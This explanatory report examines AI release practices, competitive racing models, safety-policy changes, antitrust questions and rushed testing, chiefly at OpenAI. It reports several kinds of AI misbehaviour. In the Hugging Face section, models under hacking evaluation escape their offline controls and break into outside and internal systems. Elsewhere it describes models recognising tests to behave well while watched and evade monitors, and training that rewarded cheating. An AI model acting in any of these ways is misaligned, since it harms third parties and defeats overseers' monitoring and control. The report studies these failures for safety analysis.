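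Adaptation may also require giving some people a model before others. Altman wants OpenAI to use its models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saw the need for such defences as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison 2026). Defenders benefit most if they have a model first, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Their needs are therefore a much stronger reason to build capable models and share them selectively than to give everyone access on the same day.

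### Lessons for the next model

Some lessons from one release carry over to the next. Once OpenAI has a test for sycophancy, it can run that test on every later model. A developer can also collect the tricks users find for getting round a model's refusals and train against them.

Experience with earlier models helps developers deal with faults that recur, but it is a much less secure guide to the failures that worry people most. More capable models are likely to fail in new ways, and OpenAI says in its 2025 statement that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also warns against assuming that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems by default. One reason for doubt is that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, and may behave differently in real use. A developer could therefore collect years of reassuring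 results from a series of models and still know little about how the latest would act when it had something to gain from misbehaving.

### David Robinson's objection

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

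Robinson grants that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". But he objects, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), that looking for problems and improving guardrails in response "guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". If both claims are true, the method will eventually produce an unacceptable failure, even if it worked well when the worst outcome was a chatbot that flattered its users.

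The first claim is close to true by definition, since a company can't learn from failures without having some. The failures needn't be serious, though. The aviation industry learns a great deal from near misses, and aircraft makers must still show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers. As evidence that failures are growing, Robinson cites the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing. A Chinese retelling of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, describes another failure after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nothing shut the model down automatically, and somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

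A few incidents don't establish a trend, and companies may be disclosing more than they used to. Still, a break-in at another company is a more serious failure than flattery, and the two happened little more than a year apart.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with layers of redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* describes the aim as preventing people's unavoidable mistakes from leading to a disaster. Robinson had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". He recommends that companies learn from those industries and that, before they build much more capable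 systems, they develop the science needed to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching.

OpenAI already claims to follow part of this advice. Its 2025 statement cites nuclear power and aerospace as models for stacking safeguards, so that an accident happens only if every layer fails. How much this helps depends on how independently the safeguards fail. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten, and their failures are independent, only one act in a thousand gets past all three. But a model that recognises tests might use that same ability to pass its evaluation, behave well on trial and avoid its monitor. The safeguards would then tend to fail together, and the share of dangerous acts that gets past all three could be closer to one in ten.

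One weakness of the comparison with nuclear plants is that engineers understand reactors far better than they understand language models. The New Lines Institute (2026) argued that machine learning has not met the standard of reliability that safety-critical systems require, and that better benchmark scores have not brought better guarantees. Companies therefore can't just copy the nuclear industry's methods. This could be a reason to drop the comparison, or to hold back the technology until it can meet the standard. Robinson's second recommendation suggests that he would hold it back. Nuclear engineers did not have a calm period in which to work out their methods either. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analysing such risks during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

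OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI did hold back a model in the same week, shelving the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. But OpenAI didn't dispute that trial and error produces failures. It in effect promised that safeguards will grow at least as fast as capabilities, and the incidents of that summer are a reason to want evidence beyond the company's own assurances.

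### Rare failures in an invented example

The two sides can agree on how often releases go wrong and still disagree about what to do, as a hypothetical company illustrates. It releases ten models a year, each with a 20 per cent chance of a minor flaw that does 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm is 10 × 0.2 × 1 = 2 units a year. More thorough testing would halve the risk and prevent 1 unit of harm a year, but the delay would lose 5 units of benefit a year. The company should therefore release quickly and repair flaws afterwards.

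Suppose each release also has a 1 per cent chance of a severe failure that causes a loss of 1,000 units. This adds 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 units to the expected loss. If the same testing halves both risks, it reduces the expected loss by 51 units.

| Risks in each release | Expected loss a year | Saved by testing | Cost of delay | Net effect of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws only | 2 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
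| Minor flaws and rare severe failures | 102 | 51 | 5 | +46 |

Testing is worthwhile even if the chance of a severe failure is well below 1 per cent. With these numbers, the benefits equal the cost when the chance is 0.08 per cent, or one release in 1,250. At that rate, a company making ten releases a year could expect to wait 125 years for its first severe failure, so it can't tell from its own record whether its risk is higher or lower than 0.08 per cent. Even at 1 per cent a release, it has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a severe failure for a year and a 60 per cent chance of avoiding one for five. During those years its managers would see many minor flaws quickly repaired, and would have good reason to believe that releasing early worked.

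Defenders of quick release can reasonably dispute the estimated harm from delay. If a delay also kept useful medical advice or security tools from millions of people, it might do 60 units of harm instead of 5, and the testing would no longer be worth it. Extra testing might also reduce severe risks by much less than half. The dispute depends on these numbers, and nobody has good estimates of them. An average also hides the difference between losses that a society can recover from and losses that it can't, which would leave developers no chance to improve the next release. Robinson's essay cites Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 and warned of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

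### Harm before any release

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, rejects the idea that danger begins at launch, which underlies both the argument for iterative deployment and the example above. In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, he wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A capable model with the wrong aims would already do damage during training or the company's own tests. Some outside evaluators therefore want to test models while they are still in training.

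If Hobbhahn is right, a careful launch decision protects people less than it seems to. If nine-tenths of the severe risk in the invented example arises before release, testing just before launch can reduce only the remaining tenth, and its benefit falls from 51 units to 6, barely more than is lost to the delay. Holding a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, wouldn't reduce the earlier risk either, unless the company also restricted what the model could do internally.

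When a failure stays inside the company, a defender of learning from use could rightly answer that internal deployment is the smallest and safest first step, with expert users and close monitoring. But Hugging Face was outside the company, did not use the models that attacked it, and had not agreed to take part in a test.

OpenAI has since changed its approach to account for this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models in research run in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and OpenAI tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff begin to use them. The company has also published initial guidelines for safety cases during training, according to its *Research and releases*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is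 safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one during training would put the burden of proof on the developer months before launch, when there is no public use to learn from.

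## Why companies that fear the risk still compete on speed

Safety cases and longer tests take time, and a company that takes this time may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that doesn't. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. When this pressure leads companies to lower their safety standards, they are in a race to the bottom, which can happen even if they all take the danger seriously.

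### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely, so a level of 0.9 leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

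Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are n teams with the same safety level, s, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and taking a win from a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and on those occasions it now runs slightly more risk. The gain and the loss balance when

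s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the right-hand side of the equation is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams and the same values, it is 80 per cent. For two teams, the chance of disaster falls to zero if enmity falls to 0.5 or if µ rises to 2. When µ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety, so teams gain little by taking risks.

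The model's most surprising result is that information increases the danger. With two hostile teams and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes very few precautions. AI companies are probably closest to the case where capabilities are public, because they can use each other's products and compare scores on public tests.

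These percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, teams choose a safety level once and race to a single finishing line, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can lose customers or face lawsuits after a bad launch. Real companies also don't always rush. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model is more useful for showing which conditions make a race more dangerous. It also shows that teams may cut precautions even when they regard a disaster as the worst possible outcome.

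### An example with two companies

In a simpler, invented example, two companies each choose whether to test a new model fully or rush it out. If both test, each earns 50 and the risk of a disaster is 1 per cent. If only one rushes, it earns 80, the other earns 20, and the risk is 5 per cent. If both rush, each earns 50 and the risk is 10 per cent. A disaster costs each company 200, whichever causes it. The table shows one company's expected payoff, which is its earnings minus 200 times the risk.

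| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50 − 2 = 48 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Company rushes | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 30 each, although each would get 48 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A company that would lose more than 750 in a disaster does better to test, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, rushing earns the company an extra 30 but adds 4 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so testing is better once the company's loss exceeds 30 ÷ 0.04 = 750. If the rival rushes, rushing earns the same extra 30 but adds 5 points of risk, so the threshold is 30 ÷ 0.05 = 600.

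Losses that fall on other people don't have this effect. Suppose a disaster also costs the public 10,000. The public's expected loss is 100 if both companies test and 1,000 if both rush, but the figures in the table stay the same because the companies don't pay for the public's losses. Courts can shift some of the loss onto a company by making it pay damages, but they can't take more than it has. If the company is worth 500, a disaster can cost its owners no more than 500, however many people it harms, and rushing is still more profitable.

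A leader who fears the risk might also count the public's loss. If the leader weighted it a tenth as heavily as the company's own loss, the total would be 200 + 1,000 = 1,200, and the company would test. But this depends on how much the company's testing lowers the risk. If other companies will rush anyway, and testing would lower the risk only from 10 to 9.5 per cent, rushing is still the better choice unless the total exceeds 30 ÷ 0.005 = 6,000. Several leaders can therefore sincerely fear a disaster and each still conclude that slowing down on their own would achieve too little.

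Companies that compete year after year can also each keep testing as long as the other does. A company that breaks this arrangement gets 70 instead of 48 once, but then gets 30 instead of 48 in every later round in which both rush. After two such rounds, it has lost more than it gained. The arrangement can last if each company can see whether the other is testing and both expect the competition to continue.

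### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei (2026) believes that a careful company can put careless rivals at a disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls this the "Race to the Top" and explains how it works in recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

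This would change the payoffs in the two-company example. Suppose that when one company rushes and the other tests, recruits and customers worth 25 move from the first to the second. The rushing company ends up with 45, less than the 48 it would get by testing. The careful company ends up with 35, more than the 30 it would get by rushing too. Testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and the same holds for any transfer above 22. Amodei considers these effects "very strong" but doesn't put a figure on them. Job candidates and customers can reward only what they can see, which favours published policies over, say, an extra month of unpublicised testing.

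There is some evidence that rivals copy safety practices. In a February review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Some companies had also added classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The timing fits Amodei's theory, but rivals also had other reasons to adopt these policies. METR was promoting them, and companies promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would write them. Anthropic's list of successes doesn't include any rival that copied a slower release schedule, which would have been a far greater sacrifice than writing a policy.

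Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could do harm. Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 1, and the leading team is 0.6 ahead and therefore chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a more careful team catches up to within 0.2, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2. The newcomer could be careful itself if it built up a large lead, but it would first have to go through a close race, which makes everyone less safe.

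Amodei replies that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. These sacrifices may be real, but his larger claim is that AI is less risky because Anthropic exists, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the company.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous and accepts that his concern is genuine. But it points out that Anthropic was winning the race and wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf thinks companies will abandon voluntary safety measures that become inconvenient. By contrast, banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair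 of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. In the two-company example, liability would raise the company's own loss towards 750, and it would work even if recruits and customers didn't care about safety.

Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. In September 2026, he concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention wasn't enough and that companies must also slow the growth of AI capabilities. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In the 2013 model, this fear corresponds to high enmity towards some of the other teams.

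### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies can also make their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

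OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the risk in the world and so limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give the same help. The reasoning makes much less sense for accidents, because safeguards that keep an OpenAI model from breaking into somebody's servers still prevent that harm when another company is careless.

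The main objection to the clause is that it could contribute to a race to the bottom. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival's scored 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still have the stronger safeguards. If the rival then dropped to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of "persistent ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others. The requirement to announce each change would at least make the process visible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the clause's conditions.

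In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its protections fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

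Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all showed restraint but no one gains by doing so alone. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. Anthropic concedes that the situation the policy describes "has not yet arisen", but it changed the rule because it expected that situation to arise.

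Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were ready. The strongest protections in the old policy might also have been impossible for any company to achieve alone. For example, RAND, an American research institute, had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

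The new policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The first is that Anthropic will delay development and release if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is that if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. The third is to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and costs about the same, though not necessarily to delay.

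None of these promises requires a delay in the situation that people fear most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement. The commitment to match careful competitors resembles the promise in the two-company example to test for as long as the rival does. Both work only if companies can see each other's precautions, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information. A single secretive competitor could prevent the commitment from taking effect.

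The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now release models based on arguments it finds reasonable. But thezvi credits the company with admitting this openly, which is better than breaking the old promise silently or changing it just before a launch. The criticism is fair, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors are ahead and pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic's defence is also partly right, because a pause that only handed the lead to a less careful company could make the world more dangerous. How often that would happen depends on how far behind the less careful companies are, and the policy contains no estimate of this.

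### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Companies that won't slow down alone might agree to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could make agreements or even merge, but antitrust law restricts both. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. Companies that share a method for detecting jailbreaks have a fairly good case under this rule. An agreement to improve their products more slowly is legally much riskier, because it resembles an agreement to limit output.

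On 18 September 2026, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Huamani reports that they argue an agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" reduces what subscribers get for their money. They are asking for an injunction and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

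The consumers' complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating for some weeks. The consumers cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

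Stan notes that the consumers cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their case has an obvious gap, because several leaders can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing on how much to slow or when, and companies that merely act alike don't break section 1. Lehane's remark helps the consumers more because it confirms that the companies worked together, but joint work on safety isn't necessarily an agreement to slow down.

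The consumers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but they do object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut." In the two-company example, however, neither company has a reason to slow down alone, and an agreement would leave both better off. The consumers respond that private companies shouldn't be the ones to make such an agreement. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

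Amodei's proposed waiver found little support in Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and exemptions at the same time. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes what the companies sought from Congress and regulators as a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The waiver in Amodei's essay was much narrower and covered safety conversations, which carry much less legal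 risk than agreeing on a pace.

Some specialists think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and want to structure safety talks differently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether cooperation to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome government guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

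Another expert, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case, doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that cited the race to the bottom to defend a joint slowdown would be making a very similar argument.

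The guidance most often suggested is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could help companies share test methods or report dangerous incidents to one another. But it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and sharing test methods doesn't remove the reward for releasing first. A law that set the same limits for every developer could remove that reward without any agreement between competitors. The consumers who brought the September lawsuit say they don't object to the companies asking for such a law.

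## How release deadlines affect testing and internal warnings

Competitive pressure usually affects a safety team through launch dates. If the date can't move and earlier work overruns, testers have less time, and managers have a stronger reason to resist any warning that would take more time to address. Almost all the public evidence on whether this happens concerns OpenAI. It comes from current and former staff, outside testers, a few internal documents and the company's account of how its models broke into Hugging Face.

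### Early complaints about rushed testing

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't describe a particular launch, but two months later The Washington Post reported on how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o. techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi* quotes an anonymous employee who told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

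The party is weak evidence, since people also plan parties for launches that might be delayed, though it suggests that staff expected the model to pass. The employee's second remark is more serious, but it is one person's judgment.

In the same period, current and former employees signed an open letter asking for better safety and transparency. OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and created a hotline for reporting concerns anonymously, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* A hotline makes it safer to report a problem, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a launch.

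In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to assess its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises the report and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. Some researchers at OpenAI said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons. City AM cites no documents. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests of near-final models.

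### What a one-week window can miss

A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. A one-week testing period would have ended more than seven weeks before testers found them.

Suppose testers need 60 days on average to find a certain kind of flaw and have the same chance of finding it on each day they look. Their chance of finding it within t days is then 1 − e^(−t ÷ 60), where e is about 2.718. The table gives this chance and the chance that they find all five of five such flaws, if each find is independent. These figures are invented for illustration.

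| Testing arrangement | Chance of finding one flaw | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 11 per cent | Almost zero |
| One week, with tools that work ten times as fast | 69 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Six months | 95 per cent | 77 per cent |

OpenAI's reply is partly convincing, because automation could make up for much of the lost time. GPT-4 was also a large step beyond earlier models, and its testers had to invent many of their methods. Later testers can reuse those methods on a model that differs less from its predecessor.

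Automated testing helps most with flaws that testers already know how to look for, and some work, such as Anthropic's laboratory trials on biological risk, can't go ten times as fast. Testing a near-final model can also miss problems, because the last stage of training can change how a model behaves, as it did when GPT-4o began flattering users.

### Less time and less access in 2026

By July 2026, outside testers were describing the problem as industry-wide. Some told Axios that they now had far less time to study a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't say how many testers complained or which companies they meant, and it cites no documents. It does explain that testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing. If a thorough evaluation takes 100,000 requests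 and the cap is 5,000 a day, the evaluation takes 20 days.

Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, which evaluates AI models for clients. One client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Canal said that to do this responsibly, the team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

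Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed the short windows and limited access to the fact that companies let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Testers who think this way will probably complain less in public than in private, so the published complaints may understate the problem. But testers also gain from any campaign for more access, so they have a reason to describe their current access as poor.

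More testing time wouldn't solve everything. Chan said models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that does could behave well for six months as easily as for a week.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, the models got past the controls that should have kept them offline. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI took about a week to find out. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

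OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models going online without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | Staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation |
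| 4–5 July | The models' activity caused an outage | Made repairs, then resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | The main attack took place | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert | Began stopping the tests and traced the attack to its own models |

OpenAI concedes in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report it published the same day uses the milder "could have", according to Axios. In the summary, OpenAI blames weak procedures for passing on warnings. The leaders who dealt with the outage in early July didn't understand the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

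OpenAI also had a system that monitors the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, investigated the incident separately and published 91 pages on it. But Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. They could study how the models behaved during the attack, but not why staff had let the tests continue in May and June. Those earlier decisions matter more for judging whether the company was moving too fast.

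### Warnings from staff

On 29 September, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

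Reporters saw the messages, so this is the best-documented case of OpenAI putting a release date ahead of a warning. What happened next is less certain. The two employees said that the company added no further safeguards, and they spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, also includes this detail. It adds that, according to staff, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and Altman was not deeply involved.

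Independent security researchers made a similar complaint. They said OpenAI at first paid little attention to flaws they had found, which exposed employees' messages, the company's code and users' ChatGPT conversations. A company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI takes every report seriously and acts on outside reports at once. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety work faster.

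Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the news agency reported in November (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Staff mainly feared theft, as anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

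OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores. In August, an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the changes. The size of the move suggests that the company had a lot to fix and now takes the warnings seriously.

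In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation that used hundreds of pages of internal material from earlier years, including memos Ilya Sutskever had compiled and more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, the investigation concluded that Altman repeatedly put other goals ahead of the safety commitments he championed in public. The volume of documents makes this more than gossip, but neither man is a neutral witness, because Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival and Sutskever had tried to remove Altman.

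### Launch dates and the pace of research

There is good evidence that poor monitoring let the models attack Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself says that its monitors would have caught the activity. The evidence that a launch date led executives to refuse better monitoring is weaker. According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research model that it never intended to release, so no launch date applied to it. The warnings that The New York Times describes were about OpenAI's "newest" models in general.

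Launch dates may still have mattered indirectly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was a commercial model, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, during the attack. OpenAI also runs hacking tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If executives had rejected extra monitoring to keep commercial models on schedule, research models given the same kind of test would have lacked it too.

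A company can also be in a hurry without a launch date, because each research model helps it build the next one sooner. OpenAI wrote that its repairs after the incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Safeguards can therefore delay research as well as releases, and a company could relax its launch dates and still be under pressure to do research quickly.

A shortage of time doesn't explain everything either. About six weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the main attack, and a longer testing window would only have given the models more time. OpenAI lacked somebody who understood the signs and would stop the test. It also identified two causes with no obvious link to a deadline. Its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and some of the test's tasks may have been impossible, leading the models to try increasingly risky methods.

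Knowing why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June could help to separate these explanations. If they did it to protect a schedule, haste contributed directly. If they misread the alert, better training and clearer rules would have helped more than extra weeks. Axios reports the decision but gives no reason for it. On the present evidence, a general preference for speed probably left the tests with too little monitoring, but nobody has shown that a particular release date caused the break-in.

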